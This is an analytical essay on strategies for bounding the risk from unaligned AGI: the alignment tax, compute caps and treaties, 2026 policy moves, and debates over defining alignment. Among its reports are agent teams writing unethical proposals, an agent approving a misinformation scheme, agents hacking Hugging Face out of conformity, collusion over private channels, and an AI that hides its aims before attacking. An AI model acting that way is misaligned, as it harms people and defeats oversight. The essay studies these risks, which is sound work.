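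Still, someone who is sure that every AGI is harmless has no strong reason to choose a safe system over an unsafe one of equal price and ability, and might keep the software they already have. People can fix this by building the safe method into the standard tools, so that only avoiding it takes effort. A negative alignment tax would be better still, because even people who dismissed the danger would then use the safe method for its better performance.

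Progress towards a zero alignment tax could make matters worse for a while. *Safeguarding the safeguards*, a 2023 paper on how alignment work can backfire, calls this the "dangerous valley" problem. Suppose a laboratory thinks its AGI has a 20 percent chance of turning against it, so it keeps the system switched off. Better methods then reduce the chance to 1 percent, and the laboratory decides the profits are worth the risk and switches it on. The AGI is now twenty times less likely to turn against the laboratory, but the world is in more danger because the system is running.

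Making safety easier gives a destructive builder, such as the doomsday cult, no reason to change its aims. It may even help the cult, because an AGI the cult can't control might ignore it and do something else. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) calls this the "bad principal" problem, in which aligning an AI better does more harm if the person it obeys wants to misuse it. A method that aligned an AGI with humanity as a whole would be less useful to the cult, but the cult would not have to use it.

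Some people who don't think of themselves as destructive could still prefer an AGI that took power from humans, even if a safe one were equally cheap and capable. Christiano mentions users who share an unsafe system's aims, or who value the growth of intelligence or complexity for its own sake. Others might run such a system because somebody who shares its aims is paying them.

An alignment tax of zero would therefore remove the hurried builder's motive for building unaligned AGI, but it would barely affect the other two kinds of builder. Hurried builders could still account for most of the risk today, when only a few large companies can build the most advanced systems and all of them want to make money. They would account for a smaller share if thousands of groups could build such systems.

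### How quickly the number of builders could grow

Capability can spread through open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learned during training, and once a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and train it further. The developer can't take the published copies back. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If AGI followed the same pattern, people all over the world would have their own within months of the first one. A single developer could cause this by publishing its model, even if all the others decided that doing so was too dangerous.

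Researchers have found that people can undo the safety training of open-weight models, so the extra cost of alignment to the original builder matters less. A developer could publish a perfectly aligned AGI at no extra cost, and a buyer or hobbyist could turn it into an unaligned one for far less than it cost to build. They might do this by accident, since *Safety Tax* found that training a model to reason better can damage its safety. A free method would let well-meaning users repair the damage if they noticed it, but a cult that wanted an unaligned AGI wouldn't use it.

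Capability also spreads as it gets cheaper. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with an uncertainty range of five to fourteen months. If the slowest of those rates continued for five years, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $50 million, which a large company could afford, even if chips got no cheaper. The same run would cost about $5.5 million at the central rate. At the fastest rate it would cost about $240,000, which a small town could afford.

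The price of using a model has fallen faster, but estimates of how fast vary even more. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that the price of matching a given score had been falling 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. Cheaper use helps people who already have an AGI's weights, but it doesn't let anyone train one from scratch. Any of these trends could stop before AGI is built, and the first AGI may need so much computing power that for years only a few groups can run it.

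Christiano thinks that if the alignment tax were small, governments would need to make unsafe projects only very slightly harder, and might not need an international agreement to do it. That would deter a builder who hoped to save a little money, but it would do little to discourage one who wanted an unaligned AGI and could afford to build it.

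## The view that enforced limits, not alignment, end the risk

Building an unaligned AGI requires chips, data and skilled people, and governments could try to restrict access to these. Otto Barten, who works on reducing existential risk, argued in 2023 that safety would come from such limits, whether or not researchers ever solve alignment in the narrow sense. He uses "AI regulation" to mean anything that can restrict anyone's access to advanced AI for any length of time. This includes a licence that only careful laboratories can get, as well as a halt that applies to everyone.

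### Barten's argument

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are safe from an AI takeover only if nobody ever builds an unaligned AI powerful enough to carry one out.
2. Aligning laboratory A's system doesn't stop B from building another.
3. A could stop B with a pivotal act, but no leading laboratory seems to be planning one.
4. Governments must therefore stop B, by limiting access to hardware or data.
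5. Governments that can keep advanced AI from almost everyone can also keep it from everyone, including A.
6. If they keep doing so, the risk is gone even if nobody ever solves alignment.

Barten concludes that aligning an AGI could bring huge benefits, such as cures for diseases, but would not reduce existential risk. On this view, people who want to prevent extinction should work on regulation and can leave alignment to industry.

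The first step is stronger than Barten needs, because people would also be safe if defenders could reliably beat any unaligned AGI. He allows for this by naming three routes to safety: an aligned AGI performs a pivotal act, regulation lasts as long as the danger does, or defence proves stronger than attack. These routes overlap. He describes a pivotal act as a very restrictive and illegal way of winning the contest between attack and defence, and if a government carried it out, it would also be an extreme form of regulation. Officials could achieve much the same thing legally by using aligned AIs to enforce ordinary hardware limits. Some kinds of regulation might also improve the defenders' chances.

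He doesn't claim the list is complete, and in a later discussion he added "mutual assured AI malfunction", a form of deterrence in which states sabotage any rival project that gets too close to superintelligence. He bets on regulation because he expects attack to beat defence, and because he thinks governments are more likely to agree on good limits than a laboratory is to align a superintelligence in time and then use it for a successful pivotal act.

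The fifth step is more convincing about what inspectors can do than about what politicians will do. Inspectors who can find B's chips can find A's too. But governments might adopt a rule that holds back only latecomers, which benefits leading companies and countries, and never adopt one that holds back everyone, because the leaders would lose their lead.

### Whether alignment would still help

If the rules let A carry on, everyone's survival depends on whether A's system is aligned. Barten would require companies to show that an AGI was safe before building it. They can't show this without solving alignment, so alignment clearly affects the risk under a licensing system. His conclusion is much stronger for a complete halt.

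Even then, aligned AI might help enforce the halt. Suppose somebody evades the limits and builds an unaligned AGI once every 200 years on average, and such a system always wins. The risk is then 0.5 percent a year, so the total reaches the 1 percent bound in two years. If aligned AI helped inspectors catch nine out of ten of these projects, reaching the bound would take twenty years. One reader of Barten's essay suggested that an aligned AGI could detect and prevent dangerous ones. Barten replied that only a state could legally stop people from building AI against their will, so this would be regulation with AI's help. He agreed that it might reduce the risk "somewhat", but called it far-fetched for now and thought it more important to get the regulation in place. It is reasonable to put regulation first, but by agreeing that aligned AI might help, Barten gave up the claim that alignment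 wouldn't reduce the risk.

Alignment could also shorten the halt. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) propose a halt that might last for decades. Their conditions for ending it include a field of alignment research with years of success and a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence. At a hazard of 0.5 percent a year, a halt carries a total risk of about 10 percent over twenty years and about 39 percent over a hundred. But ending the halt for A wouldn't remove the need to restrain B. Barten says the rules for everyone else would hardly change, and Scher and colleagues would also want strong controls on proliferation before lifting the halt. Alignment would make those controls unnecessary only if aligned AGIs could protect people from unaligned ones, as the commenter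 who argued for defence expects.

People would also have less reason to break the rules if they could get the benefits of AGI from a licensed, safe system. A government that hoped to cure cancer or rescue its economy would gain little from a secret project, but a doomsday cult would be no less motivated to start one.

Finally, the limits might fail. Scher and colleagues warn that leaders could one day have to weigh the risk that a secret project will build superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves. If they chose to build it, they would be much better off with a tested alignment method.

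### What lasting limits require

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed limiting the computing power used for AI. It drafted a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, based partly on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The more detailed proposal by Scher and colleagues would have the United States and China lead a coalition that stops AI development before anyone builds an AGI that can automate AI research, because such an AGI could quickly lead to superintelligence.

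The coalition would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would have ruled out training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and setting it too high could be disastrous.

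To verify the ban, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones as they leave the factory and monitor how owners use them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would need physical access at first, because methods for checking chips remotely are still at an early stage. The coalition would have to track old chips even if new ones soon outnumbered them, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

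If each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in practice, 16 of them take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations but only a week to perform 10²². The limit on chips therefore does much more to enforce the ban than to enforce the monitoring of smaller runs.

Better algorithms would weaken these limits. Scher and colleagues, relying on measurements by Ho and colleagues, estimate that the number of operations needed falls to a third each year. The table extends that trend, assuming that a good home computer performs 10¹⁴ operations a second and has enough memory.

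| Years from now | Operations needed to match a 10²⁴ run today | Time on 16 H100s | Time on one home computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years | 317 years |
| 5 | 4 × 10²¹ | 3 days | 16 months |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 18 minutes | 2 days |

If the trend continued, a cap fixed at 10²⁴ operations would after about six years allow systems as capable as those that now take 10²⁷. The trend may slow down, though, and matching a 10²⁴ run doesn't mean building an AGI.

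Governments could respond by lowering the cap. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes an international agency, similar to the one that inspects nuclear facilities, that could do this whenever algorithms improved. This works until the cap is low enough to cover home computers. Scher and colleagues don't know whether anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

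They would therefore restrict the research itself. They argue that a steady threefold improvement at least gives some warning, whereas a single discovery might not. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. An approach other than deep learning, the technique behind current AI, might need far less computing still, and they admit that chip limits would fail if it succeeded.

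Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could monitor it by interviewing them, protecting whistleblowers and using intelligence services. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also notes that researchers need computing power to test their ideas, which makes them easier to find. But the paper predicts that AI will take over much of the research, and inspectors can't learn much by interviewing scientists if AI systems are doing the work on hidden computers.

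The limits also have to apply everywhere. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that an American pause might gain six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pact between the two countries without worldwide enforcement might gain a couple of years. Under their proposal, other countries would first respond to a violator with diplomacy and sanctions, and could eventually disrupt the project. If the violator has nuclear weapons, disrupting its project carries the same danger of war as a pivotal act, although the violator would know the rules beforehand.

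### How many people will be able to build AGI

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks that within years, not decades, of the first dangerous AGI, a great many people will have enough computing power to build one. He guesses that some single chips are already fast enough to run an AGI that thinks as well and as quickly as a person, and that only the right learning algorithm is missing. He expects researchers to find that algorithm and go past human level soon afterwards. Many others in the field expect the first AGIs to need enormous computing power, and expect that requirement to fall only gradually.

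One reader objected that the chip Byrnes probably had in mind has 80 gigabytes of memory, far less relative to its speed than a brain has. Using several chips could make up for this, which would raise the cost but not change the overall conclusion much.

If Byrnes is right, persuasion won't be enough. Suppose every new developer is offered a safe design and each has a 95 percent chance of accepting it. The chance that all of the first fifty accept is about 8 percent. Byrnes doubts that every country would arrest those who refused, and expects that watching every computer would require hacking into all of them, including those in secret military laboratories. He grants that someone who thinks AGI will need far more computing power than he does could reasonably be more hopeful, because governments might be able to find and persuade a small number of builders.

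His argument weakens the case for chip limits but strengthens the case for limiting research early. Governments can't withdraw an algorithm once it is public. But before anyone has found it, the people looking for it need chips for their experiments, and a halt might delay them for a long time. For a similar reason, Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system. Once such a system exists, people only need to run it, so governments would have to control the running of systems as well as training.

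### The danger to freedom

A commenter on Barten's essay argued that guaranteeing nobody ever builds an unaligned AGI would require a regime more stable than any state in history, with enough surveillance to prevent a rebellion for centuries. Democracies divide power because they don't trust officials to use it unselfishly. The commenter could think of no institution that could stop every illegal AGI project but couldn't also silence dissidents or enrich its leaders. Even without AGI, such a regime might lock in a bad society permanently.

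Barten answered that companies could still build an AGI once they had shown it was safe, so he isn't proposing a permanent ban. He added that governments will need nearly the same rules even if A solves alignment, and that the laboratories want rules to stop others from building AGI. He expects people to keep their democracies and freedom of expression, while some companies and researchers lose the freedom to do certain things, as with plenty of other regulation.

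His second point is a good reply to anyone who hopes that alignment will make enforcement unnecessary, but, as the commenter pointed out, it does not reassure anyone who fears the enforcement itself. How far Barten's optimism is justified depends mostly on how much computing power AGI requires. If AGI takes a data centre full of specialised chips, inspectors can visit a few thousand buildings and leave everyone else alone, but if a home computer is enough, they would have to watch almost everybody.

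Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. As safeguards, they suggest shared control among several countries, narrow legal powers and openness about how officials use them. They mainly reply that the alternative is worse, because without an agreement a private company will probably build superintelligence and, if it is aligned, leave between one and ten people in control of it. This argument is strong for a halt of twenty or thirty years but weaker for a permanent one, which gives officials much longer to abuse their power.

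A government that bans every AGI would also have to maintain a long halt without the loyal, ageless AGIs that *AGI and Lock-in* relies on for stability. It would have only human officials, who retire, take bribes and lose elections.

### The limits in force at the end of 2026

No government has adopted anything like MIRI's proposal. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) repeated that catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods. MIRI's preferred plan, described in *AI governance to avoid extinction*, is to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI, and then use it for an internationally coordinated halt. MIRI's staff are less united on how to reach that halt. Scher and colleagues propose a staged version because they see no political will for the whole agreement yet. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*,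 on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises against starting with smaller steps, arguing that the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer in time.

The most serious attempt at a binding limit in the United States is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. The House bill would permanently ban any AI that surpasses people in most fields or can destroy or disempower humanity, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). It would also pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. This limit is ten times MIRI's, and two years of better algorithms could erase the difference, but the department's head would adjust the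 threshold every year. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) reports that the bill also calls for international agreements to stop people from building superintelligence elsewhere.

Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the Sanders bill to ban superintelligence, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gave it little chance of passing a Republican Congress. The Democrats then won both houses on 3 November, as HK01 reported in *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI* (2026). Neither version of the bill has left committee. Sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress in January, and President Trump could veto it.

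Trump prefers a voluntary approach. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is his administration's name for AI of every kind.) Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document in which the companies promise to monitor their models, audit their own controls and submit to outside evaluation. On 3 December they set dates for this. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and have minimum internal standards by the end of January. If the companies keep these promises, their own systems may become safer. But the accord doesn't limit what they can build, and it applies to laboratory B only if B has signed it.

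Trump's task force on AI may recommend something firmer. Its head, Jay Clayton, told an interviewer that the task force was considering a duty to report incidents, but that he didn't want to hold developers back, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force's report is due around the start of February 2027.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes September statements by the United States and China that provide for an exchange of views on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After that month's summit in Shenzhen, he said the two presidents had agreed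 that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement contained this agreement, and that Trump declared his opposition to any "globalist regulation" of AI. An incident channel might help governments react to a dangerous system, and it could be a first step towards a treaty, but it doesn't limit what either country can train.

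The companies' leaders have asked for more than their governments have given them. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development, and on 30 November he made specific proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to make later models more capable, and has delayed the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading laboratory wait 60 to 90 days. The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check its delay, because only the company knew the original date and decides when its safety work is finished.

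A legal waiting period would at least bind everyone it covered. A 90-day wait after each of ten generations of models would delay development by up to two and a half years, which might be valuable time for alignment research, but the eleventh generation would still arrive. Amodei's plan therefore relies on developers being able to make AI safe if they work carefully enough. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticises him for asserting this without arguing for it. MIRI rejects the assumption, which is why it wants a halt.

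On the same day, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for "evolving limits" on how much smarter than people superintelligence becomes, and for proof of adequate safeguards before developers pass each new capability threshold. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) quotes them and reports that Amazon unveiled an open-weight model the next day. A law along the lines Altman and Brockman describe would be a real limit in Barten's sense, but so far they have only proposed the idea in an essay.

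American export controls on advanced chips are binding, and they restrict Chinese developers' ability to build AGI by making the best hardware harder to get, though VOA notes that Washington has licensed some sales. The controls are meant to keep the United States ahead, so they do not limit American companies.

Barten expected people to support limits once they believed that AI could soon be powerful enough to take over, because in his experience of public debate they already found it easy to believe that AI would be misaligned. The commenter who argued for defence expected people to become both more afraid of AI and more eager to get it first as it grew more powerful. Events in 2026 have so far fit the commenter's prediction better. The heads of leading AI companies have warned of catastrophe and asked for rules, while Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve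 America's lead, according to The Straits Times.

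## The view that solving alignment should not be defined this way

Pivotal acts, defence, cheap safety and legal limits are rival ways to end the risk from unaligned AGI. Some people who worry about AGI don't think researchers should call that "solving alignment", and some doubt that it is a sensible goal. Carlsmith prefers a smaller goal that people could reach sooner. The computer scientist Gerrit Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that keeping AI safe is work that never ends.

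### The case for a smaller goal

Carlsmith argues partly from ordinary usage, in which aligning a superintelligence is one thing and "doing stuff with it is another". In this usage, laboratory A's engineers have done their job even if B causes a disaster, because preventing that disaster was political or military work. A definition that covered both jobs would make the engineers' success depend on a treaty they can't negotiate.

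He also distrusts the goal of permanent security from loss of control. Achieving it would require people now to solve a problem on behalf of everyone who will ever live, and he thinks that wanting this is a way of trying to control the future too much. "It is not for us to solve the whole future," he writes. He says the same of indirect solutions, such as building an institution or an AI that guarantees later people will get things right. People today know very little about life among superintelligences, and he hopes to learn from such systems, among other things, how much control is worth seeking.

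He also fears the means of achieving permanent safety, especially large amounts of top-down control. Another of his worries, which the other views mostly leave out, is that AIs may be moral patients, beings whose interests matter for their own sake. If they are, keeping every AI under human control for ever might be an injustice. He can imagine an AI being right to disobey, for example if its values were better than those of the dictator who owned it. He still thinks people should know how to prevent rogue behaviour, but whether they should always use that knowledge is a separate decision.

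His alternative is to get safe, superintelligent help and let better-advised people decide what comes next. A's AGI might report that it can't find a safe way to build a stronger successor. People would then have to deal with that, but they would hardly have found a safe way by themselves. Systems that fall short of superintelligence might already improve the situation a great deal, so some of the help could come early. He imagines people still trying to understand events and make choices, with AIs as honest assistants, and he doesn't assume that people should ever hand the whole job over to AIs.

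### What the advice leaves undone

However good the AGI's advice about B is, someone still has to choose a way to stop B or make it harmless, and then carry it out. Carlsmith deliberately leaves that choice open, so anyone who adopts his goal needs a second goal that includes making the choice and acting on it.

Putting off the choice makes sense if the advice will be much better than anything people can think of now and will come in time. But some preparations can't wait for it. If nobody has recorded who bought the world's AI chips, a superintelligence may suggest ways to find them, but B will already have its share. It also can't take back model weights that somebody has published. Suppose A's AGI needs three months to find a good plan, and carrying it out takes two years from scratch or six months if governments have already set up inspections. If B is a year behind, the plan works only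 if governments set up the inspections before A had its AGI.

The objection to permanence is weaker against a bound on total risk than against permanent safety. A bound limits the chance that people lose the future to AGI, without settling what they do with it if they keep it. The bound can also cover a limited period, such as a century. A 1 percent bound would then allow an average risk of about 0.01 percent a year, and the people alive at the end could make their own arrangements for what comes after. This would still be a good goal for anyone who wants their grandchildren to live, though it would not secure an immense future.

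The objection to the means is harder to answer. A world tyranny could satisfy the bound, so the definition doesn't distinguish acceptable ways of meeting it from unacceptable ones. People who use the definition need separate limits on what they are willing to do.

### A target that moves

Großmann objects to the idea that people can solve alignment once and for all. He sees this idea even in MIRI's demand to stop AI development until someone solves the problem. He doubts that anyone can guarantee that a complex system is aligned, and he argues that alignment has no fixed target and would not be enough even if people achieved it.

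The target is unclear partly because people's values conflict, and so can one person's instructions, intentions and interests. Even small tasks raise this problem. When researchers removed stereotypes from a language model's word associations, they cut the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female", and somebody had to judge which was the stereotype. What people would want also depends on facts they don't have. An AI that helps a drug company adjust how two proteins bind may be doing harmless work, unless a new germ turns out to rely on nearly the same binding.

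Values also change over time, and AI can change them. Großmann calls this "performative target shift". People who deal with AIs every day may become more willing to let AIs make decisions, and they would then judge the AIs by standards that the AIs helped create.

He rejects calling a system misaligned whenever its actions turn out badly. Suppose an AI had invented the transformer in 2000, just as its users wanted. If transformers caused a disaster decades later, this rule would make that AI misaligned. He thinks people should judge alignment the way courts judge negligence, by what a person could have known at the time. He grants that aligning AI with principles from a fair process is more plausible than aligning it with one correct set of values, but somebody then has to define a fair process.

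Most of these objections don't apply to the strong definition, because it doesn't require AI to serve human values in general. People who agree on little else mostly agree that they don't want to die. The definition also passes the negligence test, because it depends on a probability on a given date, not on how things turned out.

One weakness of the definition is that it counts people's loss of power to AI as a catastrophe only if they didn't agree to it. If decades of contact with AI made people glad to give up their power, their loss of it wouldn't count. Carlsmith doesn't count a handover as voluntary if AIs manipulated people into it, but he admits that the line between manipulation and persuasion can be blurry. A slow change in attitudes that no AI planned could easily be a borderline case. One remedy would be to count a handover as voluntary only while people can still reverse it.

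### Whether aligned systems form aligned groups

Großmann also argues that alignment "does not compose", meaning that systems that are each aligned may not be aligned as a group. He bases this on several recent experiments.

The most realistic of them, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), compared a single AI agent with a team of agents running on the same model, using twelve tasks in which bad behaviour helps achieve the goal. Ten were consulting jobs based on cases that American federal agencies had brought against companies. One job was to raise a regional bank's profits, which a real lender had done through discriminatory loans. The team had managers, specialists and interns who emailed each other, and the single agent had to imagine a similar discussion before it wrote its report. In the other two tasks, software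 teams built a news recommender that gained views by spreading misinformation and a hospital system that saved money by missing cases of sepsis.

With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the teams were better at meeting the business goals but worse at following Anthropic's published principles. On the consulting jobs, the single agent scored 2.9 points higher for ethics on a seven-point scale. This was partly because single agents refused more often, but excluding refusals still left a gap of 2.3 points. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also found the teams' work less ethical.

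The records suggest this happened partly because managers split each job into pieces, and agents given a narrow piece, such as a financial forecast, didn't consider the ethics of the whole job. Agents who raised concerns by email got no answer, and their colleagues then stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a way to maximise misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent did so, even though it had written a more balanced method itself.

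A newer model, Opus 4.5, did much better on two kinds of task but not on the third.

| Task | Ethics gap between single agent and team, Opus 4.1 (scale from 0 to 1) | The same gap, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendation | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap in the two OpenAI models they tried. The loss of ethics in teams therefore occurs with some models and tasks but not all, and better training of the individual model sometimes removes nearly all of it.

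De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied a simpler case. They simulated groups of 50 agents, all running on the same language model and each supporting one of two opinions. At every step, a random agent saw a list of the others' opinions and chose its own, with no memory of earlier steps. The team tested nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, from surveillance versus privacy to cats versus dogs.

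One formula fitted nearly all the results. Let *m* be the lead of the first opinion, which runs from 1 if everyone supports it to −1 if nobody does. The chance that an agent chooses it is

½ × (1 + tanh(β(*m* + *h*))),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and *h* measures the model's own leaning. Take β = 2 and *h* = 0.2. When the group is evenly split, an agent picks the opinion it leans towards 69 percent of the time. When nine tenths of the group supports the other opinion, it does so only 8 percent of the time. A group in that position stays there, with about 94 percent of its members holding the view that each would be less likely to choose in an evenly split group. If *h* were above about 0.27, the group would drift back.

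Google's Gemma 3 could get stuck like this on more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs, and the OpenAI model on about 30 percent. Outsiders can also change a group's opinion. In one case, the researchers added 35 agents that never changed their minds, and the original 50 kept the new opinion after those agents were removed. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

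"Aligned" here means only that a model follows its own default leaning, and a preference for dogs is not a safety failure. The agents also had no task and heard no arguments, so they had little to go on except how many agents took each side. An AGI's reluctance to help kill people might be far stronger than any of these leanings. However, conformity can matter in a real attack. Großmann quotes an agent from the July incident in which OpenAI's systems hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agent recognised that the attack was outside its intended task, then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

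The evidence on collusion is weaker. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave groups of agents a joint task, such as transferring patients between hospitals, and opened a private channel between two of them without asking them to collude. They measured whether the pair did better for itself, relative to its best available choices, than the other agents did. The pair's advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, but only 2 talked in a clearly more collusive way. If the channel had no effect and the advantage was equally likely to rise or fall in each model, it would still rise in 11 or more models about a third of the time.

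Großmann cites this study as evidence that private communication can reduce a group's performance. But the group's total result barely fell when nobody told the two agents with the private channel to collude. The channel also let them communicate more, and Nakamura and colleagues say they can't fully separate the effect of that from the effect of secrecy.

Großmann admits that these studies use different notions of alignment and that none of them shows the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. Opus 4.1 may have had flaws that only appeared when it worked with other agents. The experiments establish that developers can't test one agent and assume a team of its copies will behave as well, but not that perfectly aligned AGIs would form a dangerous group. That could still happen if each AGI saw too little of the whole task to notice what it would lead to.

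Even if aligned systems never combined to form an aligned whole, that would be a reason to define the goal for the whole world instead of for each system. Großmann thinks that aligning groups only moves the problem up a level, because groups then interact with people, institutions and other groups. The strong definition covers the whole world, so the problem has no higher level to move to.

He is right that people couldn't certify such a world once and then relax. He wants them to keep watching how AI affects society, to hold whoever deploys an agent responsible for what it does, and to respond quickly when something goes wrong. But the risk can be bounded even if this work never ends. Much of the Netherlands stays dry because people maintain the dykes, and a forecast of flooding there has to include the chance that they will stop.

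### Losing power without a rebellion

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose their influence even if no AI ever rebelled. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well mainly because they can't run without people. About 60 percent of American national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers, who may refuse to shoot.

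If AI does all this work better and more cheaply, that protection disappears. Companies that keep people in charge lose to those that don't, and countries face the same pressure from their rivals. States that depend on oil revenue already tend to be less responsive to their citizens, and a state that depended on taxes from AI companies might be too. Elections could continue while officials relied on AI to draft the laws and explain them.

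The obvious remedies can make things worse. If the government supports everyone who has lost a job, people can still eat, but they now rely on a government that no longer depends on them. Owning shares might not help for long either. Kulveit and colleagues mention England's landed aristocrats, who were rich when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

People might not notice for years, because they could be getting richer. Suppose AI-run businesses that serve other AI-run businesses start at 1 percent of the economy and grow by 30 percent a year, while the part that serves people grows by 3 percent. After forty years, people have more than three times their original income but less than 1 percent of the economy. In a worse version, AIs outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford food. Both could happen even if each AI did exactly what its owner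 asked.

These scenarios depend on AI continuing to improve, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises them for assuming that technological progress will be uninterrupted. A war, a long slump or an enforced halt could stop the process while people still had enough leverage to change course. The evidence for the mechanism is also mostly historical comparison, since no society has ever been able to do without human labour. But this lack of precedent also makes the mechanism hard to rule out, and Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

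Whether this counts as a risk from unaligned AGI depends on whether one looks at the outcome or the cause in the definition. The outcome would be a catastrophe, because AI systems would hold most of the power and nobody would have agreed to that combined result, although each company agreed to replace its own staff. But the cause would not be an unaligned AGI, because none of the systems need have aims that conflict with human survival or control. Carlsmith, who also leaves voluntary transfers of power out of his definition, thinks that alignment researchers have paid too much attention to preventing them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise puts gradual loss of control in its own category, as an unintentional risk that no single agent or event causes.

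This risk is best treated as separate from the one strong alignment was meant to end. Widening the definition to cover every catastrophe that involves AI would make meeting it depend on taxes, voting rights and who owns the robots, as well as on what people do about dangerous systems. The drawback of the narrower definition is that a strongly aligned world could still end badly for its people.

The two risks affect each other. An unaligned AGI could take over much more easily if AIs already ran the army, the courts and the power stations, so gradual handover raises *q*, the chance that such a system causes a catastrophe. Some ways of ending the risk from unaligned AGI would also speed up the handover. The defence in which trusted AGIs run industry and the security forces requires people to give up those jobs deliberately, and free, reliable alignment would remove one of the best reasons for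 companies to keep human staff. An enforced halt would hold back both risks while it lasted.

### Catastrophe and lesser harms

A defender of the strong definition can answer much of Großmann's argument by pointing out that the definition concerns only catastrophe. AIs that recommend false news stories, or that make official complaints so easy to write that a government office receives more than it can handle, can do serious damage without threatening human survival or control. A world might suffer such harms every year and stay far below the 1 percent bound.

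Großmann replies that this objection assumes people can tell in advance which risks are catastrophic. In a complex society, small changes can add up and cross a threshold. He gives the example of a hacking group that would have given up on an unfamiliar target if an aligned AI hadn't explained the system, interpreted its logs and adapted some old code. Each answer was harmless by itself, but together they made the attack possible.

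The example involves people misusing AI, so it would count towards the bound only if the hackers released or built an unaligned AGI. His general point also applies to catastrophes caused by unaligned AGI, because the bound covers every route to one, including routes that nobody has thought of. An estimate that leaves those out will be too low.

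## Whether defence can beat attack: the evidence

The rival views disagree partly about *q*, the chance that an unaligned takeover-capable system causes a catastrophe. No AI has yet tried to take over the world, so nobody can measure *q* directly. But researchers have analysed how an attempt might go, and in July 2026 AI agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to.

### Two kinds of takeover attempt

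In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Otto and SammyDMartin (2025) ask whether aligned AIs could stop an AI capable of taking over if it was unaligned or had a hostile owner. They describe two ways such an AI might attack.

In the slow version, people deploy the AI widely because it works well. It hides its aims while companies, and perhaps governments and armies, come to depend on it. It also gains control of factories and robots. Then it attacks once, perhaps with a new pathogen or large numbers of autonomous weapons, and disables military command at the same time.

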